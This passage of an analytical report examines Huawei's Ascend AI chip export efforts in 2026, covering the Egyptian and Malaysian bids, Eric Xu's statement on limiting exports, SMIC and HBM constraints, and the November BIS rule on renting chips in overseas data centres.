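The announcement was a setback for Huawei's hopes of becoming Egypt's main supplier of AI computing, and Lee treats it as a victory for Washington. But neither government said the new data centre replaced the tender Huawei had bid for. Egypt may have wanted both a large commercial data centre and a small government one, in which case it could still have bought the government one from Huawei.

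### Malaysia's national AI project

On 7 September 2026, Bloomberg reported that Malaysia was leaning towards Huawei for a 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) project to give the country more control over its data. Deccan Chronicle's copy of the story, *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026), describes the government as "seriously evaluating" Huawei's hardware. Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project* reports that the state-linked operator Telekom Malaysia was managing the project, which would keep sensitive government information inside the country.

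Malaysia was evaluating the 910C, one of the three chips that BIS had named in its warning. Stan (2026) noted in *Malaysia weighs Huawei chips for sovereign AI, Bloomberg reports* that no government had yet openly defied that warning. If Malaysia chose Huawei, it would be the first foreign government known to have formally picked Chinese AI chips over American ones.

*Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* (Wang, 2026) reported that Malaysia had not announced a supplier by early September and that the number of chips was still unclear. The prime minister's office, the digital ministry and Huawei did not respond to Bloomberg's questions. The government had good reason to be cautious after retracting its deputy minister's announcement the year before.

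The project's entire $494 million budget would buy at most about 30,000 910C chips at the September price in China of more than 110,000 yuan (about $16,500) each. The actual order would have to be much smaller, because the project also needed buildings, networking and software.

It is also unclear where Huawei would have found the chips, because DIGITIMES had reported in late August that the 910C was sold out in China. Huawei could have set some aside for Malaysia or made more from its remaining stock of foreign memory, but that would have left fewer for Chinese customers. The 950 was hard to substitute because its production was still limited.

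### Why Huawei offered better chips in 2026

In 2025 Huawei kept the 910C for Chinese customers and offered foreign buyers only the 910B. A year later it was offering Egypt its newest generation, and Malaysia was evaluating the 910C. Stan suggests that a completed sale would show that Huawei had foreign customers and could now supply them. Huawei's output had risen, but the shortage at home had worsened, so it was not exporting a surplus.

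Huawei may have been willing to give up a small number of good chips to win its first foreign government customers. The Egyptian order was only about 0.1 percent of the chips that Epoch AI expected Huawei to make in 2026. Adeli points out that a government that builds its systems on Ascends is also likely to need Huawei's maintenance, software and later chips. The first order could therefore be worth far more to Huawei than selling the same chips to a Chinese internet company.

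The Chinese government also supported a campaign, led by Huawei, to export Chinese AI technology, according to *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by The Straits Times. Guo Ping, who chairs Huawei's supervisory board, told new employees in September that the company wanted Ascends to run every AI model in China and beyond. A person familiar with Huawei's approach told Bloomberg that its strategy in each country largely followed that country's diplomatic relations with Beijing. This helps explain why Huawei pursued such a small order in Egypt.

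### What attracted and deterred buyers

Potential buyers said very little in public, so their motives are partly guesswork. Malaysia was the clearest about wanting control over its data. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim had said that the country did not want merely to consume technology developed abroad, according to *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of Bloomberg's report. But a government can keep its data at home by putting any company's chips in a local data centre. Huawei could also offer a supply of chips that did not depend on American export licences, although the buyer would then depend on Huawei.

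Buyers' access to American chips seems to have strongly affected their interest in Huawei's. The Emirates could expect large quantities of Nvidia chips and showed no interest in the 910B. Egypt needed an American licence for each shipment of advanced chips, and by July 2025 the Commerce Department had drafted a similar requirement for Malaysia and Thailand. With so few cases, this pattern could be a coincidence, but countries with less secure access to Nvidia would plausibly look harder at alternatives.

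Egypt also needed computing power soon, which made Huawei's 12-month schedule attractive. Egypt's national AI strategy, adopted in 2025, aimed to support more than 250 AI companies, and Adeli argues that without its own infrastructure Egypt would have to rely on foreign cloud providers. Huawei's bid also included finished surveillance applications, so the government would not have to develop its own.

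Adeli also expected Huawei to be cheaper than an American supplier. Neither side has published prices that would confirm this, and prices in China suggest otherwise for a buyer who can get Nvidia's best chips. A 950DT costs 250,000 yuan, or about $37,500. Matching one Nvidia B300 in 4-bit calculations would take almost seven of them, costing about $250,000, while Nvidia's flagship chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each. Huawei could have given foreign governments a discount, but it had recently raised the 950DT's price by 60 percent, telling customers that components were scarce. A system that needs more chips for the same work also tends to use more electricity.

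Huawei's software was another disadvantage. Buyers would have to move their programs from CUDA to CANN, and Korean industry observers warned that they also risked becoming locked in to Huawei's system. The observers also expected resistance because of security concerns and distrust of Chinese technology. The software problem is smaller for a government that mainly wants to run DeepSeek's models, which already work on Ascends, or applications that Huawei and its partners supply.

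American pressure probably mattered more to governments than these technical drawbacks, although there is no direct evidence that it stopped a sale. Malaysia retracted its announcement within a day, and a Saudi state-backed AI fund had said it would divest from China if the United States asked. Despite the warning, Malaysia was considering Huawei again in 2026, and one person familiar with its discussions said the government regarded the choice as purely commercial.

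## September 2026: Huawei rules out a broad expansion abroad

Huawei opened its annual Connect conference in Shanghai ten days after Bloomberg's report on Malaysia. David Wang, one of the company's rotating chairmen, gave the keynote on 17 September and brought forward the release dates of two Ascend chips. Eric Xu, another rotating chairman, met reporters that day with Liao Heng, chief scientist of HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design arm. In answer to a question there, Xu ruled out a broad expansion abroad.

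### What Xu told reporters

A reporter asked whether Huawei planned to sell the Atlas 950, its system of up to 8,192 Ascend chips, outside China. Xu replied that Huawei could not meet demand even in China and so had no plans to expand internationally "in a fully-fledged way". He said demand was very strong in several countries, where Huawei was running tests and supplying limited volumes. This wording comes from Huawei's English summary, published in Media OutReach Newswire's *Huawei Pioneers a New Computing Architecture for the AI Era* (2026).

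中国经济网 (China Economic Net) published a longer Chinese version, in which Xu called the foreign volume "very small". This version also includes a question about Malaysia, which was considering the Ascend 910C for its national AI project. Asked how Huawei would balance customers at home and abroad, Xu said that Chinese customers who urgently needed computing power came first. He said Huawei would serve the few customers abroad who could not buy chips elsewhere or who insisted on having an alternative. Xu acknowledged that Ascend still trailed its competitors, and said that customers chose it for geopolitical reasons and to avoid depending on one supplier.

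Xu's answer also confirmed that some Ascend chips had already gone abroad, although neither Huawei nor any foreign customer had announced a completed sale. Xu did not name the countries or give a quantity, and "supply" could include machines that Huawei lent for testing.

The news coverage agrees with these summaries. Reuters' *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet* (2026) mentions the shortage in one sentence at the end of a story about AI safety. Shqipmedia's *Lufta e çipave IA/ Huawei kufizon shitjet jashtë Kinës, kërkesa tejkalon prodhimin* (2026), which relays a fuller Reuters account in Albanian, reports that Xu ruled out a broad expansion while Huawei continues to supply limited quantities to some foreign markets.

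### Did Huawei shelve a global rollout?

Four days later, Tom's Hardware ran a stronger headline, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026), which describes Huawei as stopping something it had planned or started. Xu did not say that Huawei was cancelling or postponing any launch. The company's known plans were separate efforts in particular places, such as the South Korean launch due in the fourth quarter and the possible use of Ascends in its Latin American cloud, and Xu mentioned neither of these.

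The headline has some basis. In March Huawei had offered its Atlas systems to customers worldwide, and six months later it stepped back from that offer by saying it had no plan for a full expansion. But this had little immediate effect on Huawei's competitors. The article's summary line, "AMD and Nvidia no longer have to worry", would make more sense if Huawei had been exporting enough chips to take business from them.

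Huawei had also not given up its long-term ambitions, even if it lacked the chips to pursue them at the time. *Huawei's Big Bets on Becoming Nvidia* (Zhou, 2026), published two days before the conference, summarizes a talk to new employees in which supervisory board chairman Guo Ping said Huawei's goal in computing was to become Nvidia. Huawei still promised to "offer a new option for the world" in its English press release on Wang's keynote, carried in newswit's *Huawei Launches the World's First NPO-based SuperPoD* (2026).

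### Why earlier release dates do not add capacity

Wang announced that the Ascend 960DT would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule, and the 960PR in the third quarter, one quarter ahead. The Ascend 970 would follow in 2028 and a new chip, the 980, in 2029, according to 财经网's *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026). Huawei's 2025 roadmap gave a single date for the 960 generation, the fourth quarter of 2027. Huawei has now split the generation into two chips and scheduled the DT first, whereas with the 950 it released the PR first.

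A release date depends mainly on when engineers finish a design and get it working. The number of chips Huawei can sell depends on how many logic wafers SMIC can process, how much memory Huawei can buy and how many packages work after assembly. At the press session, Xu said that the 960's specifications were the same as a year earlier and only the schedule had changed. Xu added that the chip contains HBM, so it could not move forward without progress in HBM.

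Each 960 is to have 288 gigabytes of memory, three times as much as the smaller version of the 950DT. Epoch AI estimated that Chinese HBM would be enough for 240,000 of those 950DTs in 2026. The same amount of memory would be enough for only 80,000 of the 960s.

The 960 also needs faster memory. If it has eight stacks, each has to deliver 1.2 terabytes per second, compared with about 1 terabyte per second for each of the 950DT's four stacks. The higher speed is roughly that of HBM3E, which CXMT was just beginning to make in small quantities in autumn 2026.

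SMIC's production capacity is another constraint. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend takes about eight months from wafer to finished package. At that pace, SMIC had to start the logic wafers in July 2026 or earlier for any 960DT to be finished by the end of March 2027. Unless SMIC had spare capacity, an earlier 960 means fewer 950s or phone chips in the short term.

The 960DT will also arrive soon after the 950DT, the chip it replaces. Xu said that systems built on the 950DT were still in testing and that large-scale supply would begin at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The 960DT is due in the same quarter or the one after, so Huawei will have to divide its best memory between the two chips. Customers will wait longer for complete systems; 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn) reported that Huawei would release the air-cooled and liquid-cooled versions of its 960 system in the third and fourth quarters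 of 2027.

A chip can take months to become widely available after its release. Huawei released the 950PR on schedule early in 2026, but it was still scarce in September.

By Huawei's own schedule, customers could not buy the new system for at least nine months after the announcement, but some commentary treated it as if it already existed. *Huawei unveils new chip technologies* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, quoted George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group as saying that Huawei had "achieved this upgrade in just a year", though Huawei had only announced the upgrade in that time. Chen also noted that the launch came less than two weeks before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, which may have given Huawei a reason to publicise early dates.

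### Systems of 4,096 chips and 15,488 chips

Reports of the conference give different sizes for Huawei's next system because they describe different products. Wang presented the Atlas 960E, which links up to 4,096 Ascend 960 chips. The 15,488 figure in the Tom's Hardware headline matches the Atlas 960 that Huawei announced in September 2025. The headline's speed of 120 exaflops doesn't fit either system. Huawei rates the 4,096-chip system at 16 exaflops in 4-bit calculations, so 15,488 of the same chips would deliver about 60 exaflops.

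Much larger chip counts are for clusters, which join many SuperPoDs. *Huawei aims to deliver faster AI chips, faster* (Cooter, 2026) reported a maximum of 512,000 chips, or about 125 of the new systems. Wang said a cluster could reach one million chips with a different network layout.

Huawei calls the design behind these machines Peerium. In an ordinary AI server, a central processor controls the AI chips, and data often passes through several kinds of connection to reach another machine. Peerium lets AI chips, central processors, memory and storage communicate as equals over one network, UnifiedBus. Every processor can address memory anywhere in the system as if it were part of the same computer.

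The design also changes how the chips coordinate. In the standard method, bulk synchronous parallel computing, each processor does part of a job, exchanges results and waits for all the others to finish before starting the next step. One slow chip among a million could delay all the others. Huawei's version is "nested", which suggests that smaller groups go through these steps among themselves before the whole system has to synchronise.

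Using one protocol everywhere saves time when data leaves a cabinet. Liao said that switching between two protocols, as Nvidia's systems do, takes microseconds, while passing data between the two levels of a UnifiedBus network takes about 150 nanoseconds. Xu said that Nvidia's connections carry 1.8 terabytes per second inside a rack and 0.2 between racks, while Huawei's carry up to 0.8 between cabinets. By these figures, Nvidia's links within a rack are still more than twice as fast as Huawei's links between cabinets.

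Better networking could ease the shortage a little by getting more work out of each chip. Wang said that in conventional clusters, communication takes up more than 40 percent of training time. Huawei simulated a 100,000-chip cluster and found that the chips used 2.75 times as much of their theoretical speed when the cluster was built from 4,096-chip systems as when it was built from eight-chip servers.

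That result is probably close to a best case. If communication took exactly 40 percent of training time, removing all of it would make training only 1.67 times as fast. Communication would have to take about 64 percent of the time for its removal alone to make training 2.75 times as fast. Eight-chip servers are also a weak baseline, since Nvidia already sells racks of 72 chips and Huawei sells systems of 384.

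Huawei has made more progress selling that older system. Wang said more than 1,000 of the 910C systems were in use, up from just over 300 a year earlier. If all were full, they would contain at least 384,000 chips. That is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate of 610,000 910C chips in 2025 and another 430,000 in 2026, if the remaining chips were sold in smaller servers or have not yet been installed.

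Wang also said that Atlas 950 systems were already in commercial use at scale, which seems to conflict with Xu's remark that the 950DT systems were still in testing. Both statements could be true if the systems in use were smaller or contained the 950PR. The Atlas 950 that Huawei exhibited in July had 1,024 chips, one-eighth of the full number, according to 华尔街见闻.

### Has Ascend overtaken Nvidia in China?

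In the answer ruling out a broad expansion, Xu also said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market was hard to measure, but that Ascend "should" already have passed it, based on the data Huawei could collect. The Chinese word, 应该, expresses an inference and could also be translated as "probably". Huawei's English summary omits this qualification and states that Ascend "has surpassed NVIDIA". Xu gave no market share and did not explain whether he was counting chips, revenue or computing power, as 虎嗅网 pointed out.

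Xu is almost certainly right about sales in 2026. Nvidia's H200 sales to China brought in less than $890 million in the quarter to July. Huawei expected $12 billion from AI chips over the year, an average of $3 billion a quarter, nearly all from Chinese customers. Even if Huawei earned only a third of that average in the slow early months, it would still have been ahead. Bernstein's forecast for the year also puts Huawei far ahead.

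The claim is much less certain for the chips already installed in Chinese data centres. Nvidia had two-thirds of the market as recently as 2024, by Bernstein's estimate, and its chips from those years are still running. Sales figures for China also leave out smuggled Nvidia chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Both governments had restricted Nvidia's sales, so Huawei could gain share without having to beat Nvidia in direct competition. Its sales lead therefore does not show that Ascend is as good as Nvidia's chips, and Liang reported in August that Chinese chips still could not fully replace the H200. Exporting is difficult for Huawei partly because the customers Nvidia lost wanted more chips than Huawei could make.

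### How much of Huawei's output foreign deals would take

The known foreign deals are small enough that Huawei could fulfil them without noticeably reducing supply in China. The table compares them with one full Atlas 950 and two much larger Ascend installations, using Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. The figure for Malaysia is the number of chips the government could buy if it spent its whole $494 million budget on them at $20,000 each.

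| Order or system | Ascend chips | Share of 2026 output |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt's tender | 2,008 | 0.13% |
| One full Atlas 950 | 8,192 | 0.5% |
| Malaysia's project, at most | 24,700 | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek's planned data centre | 160,000 | 11% |
| Cluster that Huawei was deploying in September | 256,000 | 17% |

At its average rate for the year, Huawei would make enough chips for Egypt in half a day and enough for Malaysia in six days. The Malaysian figure depends on the price. Malaysia's budget would buy 41,000 chips, or 2.7 percent of output, at the 950PR's September price of about $12,000, but only 13,000, or 0.9 percent, at the $37,500 Huawei was quoting for the 950DT. The real order would be smaller in each case because part of the money would go to buildings, networking and software.

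An order can be harder to fill than its share of all Ascends suggests, because customers want particular chips. Malaysia was considering the 910C, and an order for 24,700 would take almost 6 percent of the 430,000 that Epoch AI expects for 2026. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* cites Bloomberg's sources as saying Huawei planned to make 600,000, in which case the order would take about 4 percent. Huawei could still supply that many, but some Chinese customers would notice the reduced supply. Egypt's difficulty was timing, since the 950DT was not yet available in quantity to anyone.

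Xu's statement is therefore consistent with both deals. Egypt and Malaysia also fit the two groups of foreign customers Xu said Huawei would serve. Egypt needed a US licence for every advanced American chip, and Malaysia wanted more control over its computing.

If Huawei set aside 10 percent of its output for broad commercial sales abroad, Chinese companies would get 150,000 fewer chips, about 75 times the number in Egypt's tender. Even that would not make Huawei a major supplier abroad. The Emirates and Saudi Arabia alone had agreed to buy well over a million Nvidia and AMD chips over several years. If those chips are about as powerful as the average Nvidia chip of 2026, Huawei would need more than four years at its 2026 production rate to make enough Ascends to match their combined computing power.

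Chinese demand is also likely to grow. Liao expected six or seven Chinese laboratories to be training models with 10 to 40 trillion parameters within two years, and said that such models need clusters of roughly 256,000 chips. Six of these clusters would need about 1.5 million chips, as many as Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in total in 2026. Liao works for the company that hopes to sell the clusters, and the laboratories may need fewer chips than that. But even two clusters would use a third of Huawei's expected 2026 output.

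### Why Huawei is limiting exports

Xu's explanation, a shortage of chips, has the most evidence behind it. Prices for all the main Ascend models had risen, the 910C had sold out, and DeepSeek had said publicly that it was waiting for more 950 systems. Huawei did have a reason to emphasise the shortage, because it had little to show for more than a year of offers abroad, and a lack of chips was less embarrassing to admit than a lack of customers. But that objection is weaker because Huawei's word is not the only evidence of a shortage.

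Xu was less convincing about the cause of the shortage. He said that China's bottlenecks were basically the same as the world's, because no one in the industry had prepared for such a surge in demand for AI. Suppliers of memory and optical parts are short of capacity everywhere, but foreign chip companies can buy HBM from Korea and use factories with EUV machines, and Huawei can't. Xu came closer to acknowledging this when he said that Huawei's chip designs had no problems but were constrained by the manufacturing processes available in China. He expected supply to match demand worldwide in about 2029 and in China somewhat later. If the shortage is the reason Huawei isn't expanding abroad, the limits could last for several years.

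The shortage forced Huawei to choose between customers, and it probably chose Chinese ones because of Beijing's priorities. The government had told companies to use domestic chips and was blocking many purchases from Nvidia, so every Ascend that Huawei exported could leave a Chinese company without a good substitute. Xu called full self-sufficiency in chips the only way forward for the government and industry, and said that China could not accept a supplier that agreed to sell one day and refused the next.

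There is no public evidence that Beijing ordered Huawei to limit exports, and Beijing supported Huawei's campaign to sell AI technology abroad. A few prominent government deals would advance that campaign while keeping exports limited. Huawei also has commercial reasons to put China first. Its largest customers are in China and buy far more chips than Egypt, and the developers who learn to program Ascends for them make the chips more useful to everyone else.

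American legal pressure explains foreign buyers' caution better than it explains Huawei's decision to hold back. Washington warned in 2025 that anyone who uses an Ascend chip could face penalties, which may have kept some governments from asking for a quote. If that were the main obstacle, Huawei should have had chips available for export and too few buyers. But Xu said countries with strong demand could get only small quantities, although he had an interest in saying so.

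Cooter suggests that Huawei may be building large clusters from modest chips partly to win customers while avoiding regulators' attention. The 2025 warning would still apply to buyers, because even a single 950 exceeds the American performance threshold.

Weak software may also have reduced foreign demand, but it has become less of an obstacle for the most advanced developers. Liao said that the software had been a huge barrier two years earlier, because researchers had learned to write their models in PyTorch, a popular programming library, and run them through CUDA. Newer models are too complex to run efficiently that way. Leading laboratories now write more of the low-level code that runs directly on the chip, and they use new programming languages that depend less on CUDA. Since they already do this work, adapting a model to Ascend takes less extra effort.

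This helps DeepSeek more than it would help an Egyptian ministry or a Malaysian cloud operator, which would have few engineers able to write such code, so Huawei would have to provide its own. Xu said Huawei supports Chinese laboratories directly when they train models on its systems. Offering the same help in a new country could require a local team even for a system of a few thousand chips, while in China the same number of engineers could support a cluster many times larger.

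## October to December 2026: new US rules and longer waits

Chinese companies had been renting large numbers of Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. On 19 November 2026, two months after Xu said that Huawei would put Chinese customers first, a BIS rule took effect that requires a US licence for much of this business. The rule gave Chinese customers another reason to want Ascends. By early December, no decision had been reported on Huawei's bids in Malaysia and Egypt, and no delivery of the Ascend 950DT had been confirmed.

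### Which overseas data centres need a licence

Before November, US export rules controlled where an AI chip went but usually not who used it over the internet. BIS concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that its rules did not cover cloud computing services, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not import an Nvidia chip could therefore legally rent the same chip in Malaysia. It could not easily buy chips for its own data centre there, because shipping advanced chips anywhere outside the United States to a company headquartered in China required a licence. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) describes June guidance that restated this requirement.

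BIS (2026) said the new rule would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips. Under the rule, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies, including foreign subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is in China. The same requirement applies to chips for data centres serving customers from Macau and from other countries under a US arms embargo.

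"Significant" means more than 12 million points of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS uses the same score to decide whether a single chip is restricted, but here adds it up over all the chips that serve these customers. An H100 scores about 15,800 (1,979 × 8), so the limit equals about 760 H100s. That many chips can adapt an existing model or run one for a modest number of users, but the largest training runs use tens of thousands.

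An operator can't avoid the limit by dividing the chips among several buildings. The rule counts data centres as one facility if they share resources and balance work over a network. The rule also applies if an operator buys chips for other customers and later decides to rent them to Chinese ones.

Data centres that already provided more than the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one could "face future export restrictions", which for most operators would mean losing access to new Nvidia chips. Morrison Foerster say some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals are contestable. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems. BIS could still revise the rule after the public comment period ends on 19 January.

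The 90-day period allowed existing rentals to continue legally into December. New projects were affected first. Bankers stopped work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance, according to the Straits Times article *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026). Benjamin Ho, a strategist at Maybank Investment Banking Group, told the newspaper that at least two of Nvidia's server partners had suspended deliveries to customers in South-east Asia.

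### How much computing power Chinese companies could lose

Overseas data centres supplied roughly 30 percent of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies, according to Sigrid Wang, an analyst at the Chinese advisory firm Hutong Research. Kok and colleagues do not explain how Wang reached this figure. They also cite the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which before the rule estimated that Chinese companies would be able to use computing power abroad equivalent to about 1 million H100s at the end of 2026.

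A rough check suggests that 30 percent is a reasonable figure. If 1 million H100-equivalents are 30 percent of the total, Chinese companies have about 3.3 million, including 2.3 million at home. By Epoch AI's estimates, Huawei's output in 2025 and 2026 comes to about 1.4 million. Other Chinese chips and the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies bought in earlier years could plausibly make up the rest.

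Huawei could not replace that much computing power quickly. An Ascend 950 is equivalent to about half an H100, so matching what Chinese companies rent abroad would take roughly 2 million 950s. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.07 million in 2026, and Chinese customers already want more than that.

The effect on companies' plans for 2027 could be even larger. The Institute for Progress had expected overseas capacity to grow by 1.8 million H100-equivalents, to 2.8 million, by the end of 2027. That increase is about twice the computing power of all the Ascends that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

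Chinese companies will probably lose less than the full amount, because BIS can grant licences, operators can keep serving Chinese customers below the limit, and some companies may break the rule. Others may scale back their plans instead of buying replacements, and computing power that serves users outside China may be hard to move into China.

Even so, a company that loses access to rented Nvidia chips has few alternatives to a domestic chip. It can buy Ascends or rent from a Chinese cloud company, which then needs more chips itself. Chinese authorities had told companies to keep Nvidia chips for their operations abroad, and the new rule restricts that use. Overseas data centres can't easily replace their Nvidia chips with Ascends, because Huawei is limiting exports and BIS warned in 2025 that using an Ascend could break US law.

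Much of the extra demand could fall on the 950DT, Huawei's scarcest Ascend chip, which it designed for training. A company could reduce its need for 950DTs by running its models on 950PRs and keeping the Nvidia chips it already had in China for training, but the 950PR was also in short supply.

### How the rule could affect Tencent, Alibaba and Moonshot

Tencent was the first of the large internet companies to describe the damage, on an earnings call on 18 November. Its president, Martin Lau, said a future generation of Hunyuan, Tencent's family of AI models, could take longer to develop with less access to advanced computing power. "It sets everyone back in China," Lau said. The next day, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company could scale back its long-term target for expanding its data centres.

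Alibaba's warning does not necessarily mean it wants fewer Ascends, because a company that can't get enough chips has less reason to build data centres for them, even if its customers want more computing power. Both executives were also talking about what might happen, and neither company had reported losing a particular data centre. The deadline for existing services was still three months away.

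Ho considered the start-ups Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, and MiniMax the most vulnerable, because they would have to rent computing power from larger rivals. Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba had invested early in data centres inside China. They also sell cloud services to other companies, so in a shortage they can keep chips for their own models instead of serving start-ups.

### Nvidia's H200 sales in China

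Nvidia's sales inside China offered no relief. Kok and colleagues reported that by late November the company had confirmed it was no longer shipping the H200 there, although it held some American licences. They also cited a Reuters report of 5 November that the Chinese government had withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong.

If the number is right, Beijing turned away computing power equal to about two-thirds of Huawei's estimated output for 2026, since an H200 does as many calculations per second as an H100. It would take about 1.2 million Ascend 950s to match the shipment. The H200 is also better suited to training than the 950PR, the only 950 on sale at the time.

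But the figure of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's reported sales. At an assumed price of $20,000 each, the chips would be worth $12 billion, while Nvidia's H200 sales to China came to less than $890 million in the quarter to July. Nvidia may have sold most of the chips later, or the figure may include planned deliveries rather than only chips already waiting in Hong Kong.

American policy also limited how many H200s Nvidia could sell to China. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that the US would refuse such exports with case-by-case review. It capped sales to China at half the amount of the same product supplied to US customers. To send 600,000 H200s to China, Nvidia would need to supply at least 1.2 million to American users. Applicants also had to list any remote users from China and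 several other countries, so BIS was already paying attention to rented computing power ten months before the new rule.

The end of H200 shipments probably added little to demand for Ascends, because so few H200s had been arriving. Sigrid Wang said Chinese chipmakers would have "a huge gap to fill" if Nvidia stopped supplying China altogether. She put Nvidia's share of the market in 2025 at 55 percent, well above Bernstein's estimate of about 40 percent. By either estimate, most of the gap had opened before the autumn and was already part of the shortage Xu described in September.

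Customers could not count on Nvidia to reopen the market. On 23 November, Nvidia reinstated as chief executive Jensen Huang, who had been one of the strongest advocates in Washington of selling chips to China. But its board had also set up a committee to oversee national security risks and compliance with export controls. George Chen of The Asia Group expected the company to become more careful to avoid another accusation of being too close to China. Huang's return also could not change Beijing's preference for domestic chips.

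### SMIC at 98 percent of capacity

SMIC, which makes the logic dies for the 950, had little room to increase production. Ho said in November that SMIC was operating at 98 percent of capacity, up from the 93.7 percent it reported for the second quarter. Kok and colleagues do not say where Ho got the figure. If both numbers measure the same thing and capacity did not change, SMIC was processing nearly 5 percent more wafers than in the spring. Running at 100 percent would add only another 2 percent.

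Ho's figure, like the earlier one, probably covers the whole company, so it is weak evidence about SMIC's 7-nanometre-class lines, which may have been full for much longer. Still, it suggests that SMIC could not make many more Ascend dies just by using idle machines. SMIC would have to install new equipment, raise yields or take capacity from other customers.

The November rule could bring SMIC more of those customers. US rules treat an advanced logic chip designed by an unapproved company as a restricted data-centre chip unless the factory or packaging firm can show otherwise. The new rule leaves fewer ways to show this, and the options depend on where the designer and its parent company are based. This makes it harder for Huawei to get foreign dies through an intermediary, as it did with TSMC's. If other Chinese designers lose access to foreign factories, they will also have to compete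 for SMIC's limited capacity.

### DeepSeek's wait for the 950DT

Ho also said that buyers such as DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year for the latest chips. Kok and colleagues do not name the chip, but the figure probably comes from an early September Bloomberg report about DeepSeek's planned data centre in Inner Mongolia. Outlook Business' *DeepSeek bets on 160000 Huawei chips to power AI push* cites Bloomberg's estimate that Huawei could need more than a year to fill DeepSeek's order for Ascend 950DTs.

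If that is the source, the wait concerns one very large order for a chip that Huawei had not yet released, so it doesn't mean that every customer has to wait a year for every Ascend. The estimate also predates both Xu's statement and the BIS rule, so it can't be evidence that the rule made waits longer. Losing rented chips would probably lengthen waits, but there are no published delivery times from before and after November to compare.

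DeepSeek wants at least 160,000 of the chips. Bloomberg's sources expected a shortage of parts such as advanced memory to limit 950DT production to the low hundreds of thousands in 2026. If Huawei made 240,000 a year, filling DeepSeek's order would take two-thirds of production for one year, or one-third for two years. *DeepSeek планує велике замовлення на чіпи штучного інтелекту від Huawei* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of the Bloomberg story, reports that Huawei was also trying to export small volumes.

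A year's delay might not leave the data centre empty. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* reports that the site could begin partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028, so DeepSeek may not be able to install most of the chips before then. But DeepSeek evidently wanted them sooner than Huawei was offering, since Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* reports that it asked Chinese officials to encourage Huawei to speed up delivery. This suggests that DeepSeek could not get the chips sooner by paying more.

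DeepSeek will probably need more Ascends later. The 160,000 chips would use only part of the site's planned gigawatt-scale capacity, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). In October, Shan and Patel wrote in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (2026) that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs" and would probably rely mainly on Huawei by 2028, or even 2027. They thought Huawei's software was already mature, a more favourable view than most developers held in the spring.

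### Did the 950DT ship on time?

In its roadmap, Huawei had promised the 950DT for the fourth quarter of 2026. By early December there were no public reports of a customer receiving one. The quarter had several weeks left, so Huawei had not yet missed its deadline.

DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that Huawei would start supplying DeepSeek with training chips as early as the fourth quarter, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. The chips were probably 950DTs, the only new Ascend training chips Huawei had scheduled for that quarter.

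Bloomberg's sources, however, said DeepSeek planned to use its 950DTs to run models and had no current plans to train on them. Liang may have meant a smaller batch for experiments, or the company may have changed its plans between the two reports. Neither account confirms that any chips arrived.

Even if Huawei meets the date, few customers may be able to use the chip before 2027. Xu said in September that large-scale supply of 950DT systems would begin at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. That schedule could still fit Bloomberg's forecast of hundreds of thousands of chips in 2026 if Huawei finishes many of them late in the year and then assembles and tests the systems. It is harder to reconcile with the late-November report that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume.

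### Malaysia, Egypt and other foreign buyers

Malaysia had not announced a supplier for its 2 billion ringgit national AI project by early December, so it was still unknown whether the country would buy the Ascend 910C. The November rule gave the government a new reason to consider Huawei. It requires a licence to send advanced American AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS sees a risk that buyers there will divert them to China. Data centres of US-based companies are exempt, but the exemption does not cover Telekom Malaysia, which was managing the project.

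Malaysia could still rent computing power from an American cloud company with a data centre in the country. That would avoid the new licence but give the government less control over its computing, and such control was one of the project's main purposes. Ascend chips can be shipped without Washington's approval, although BIS's 2025 warning means Malaysia could be penalised for using them.

On 1 December, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that the government had asked the United States for the names of companies importing Nvidia chips because it could not enforce the rules without them. But Malaysia had also ordered the operators of its 117 approved data-centre projects not to do business with Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, or six of its affiliates. The United States had blacklisted them in November on suspicion of diverting Nvidia hardware to China.

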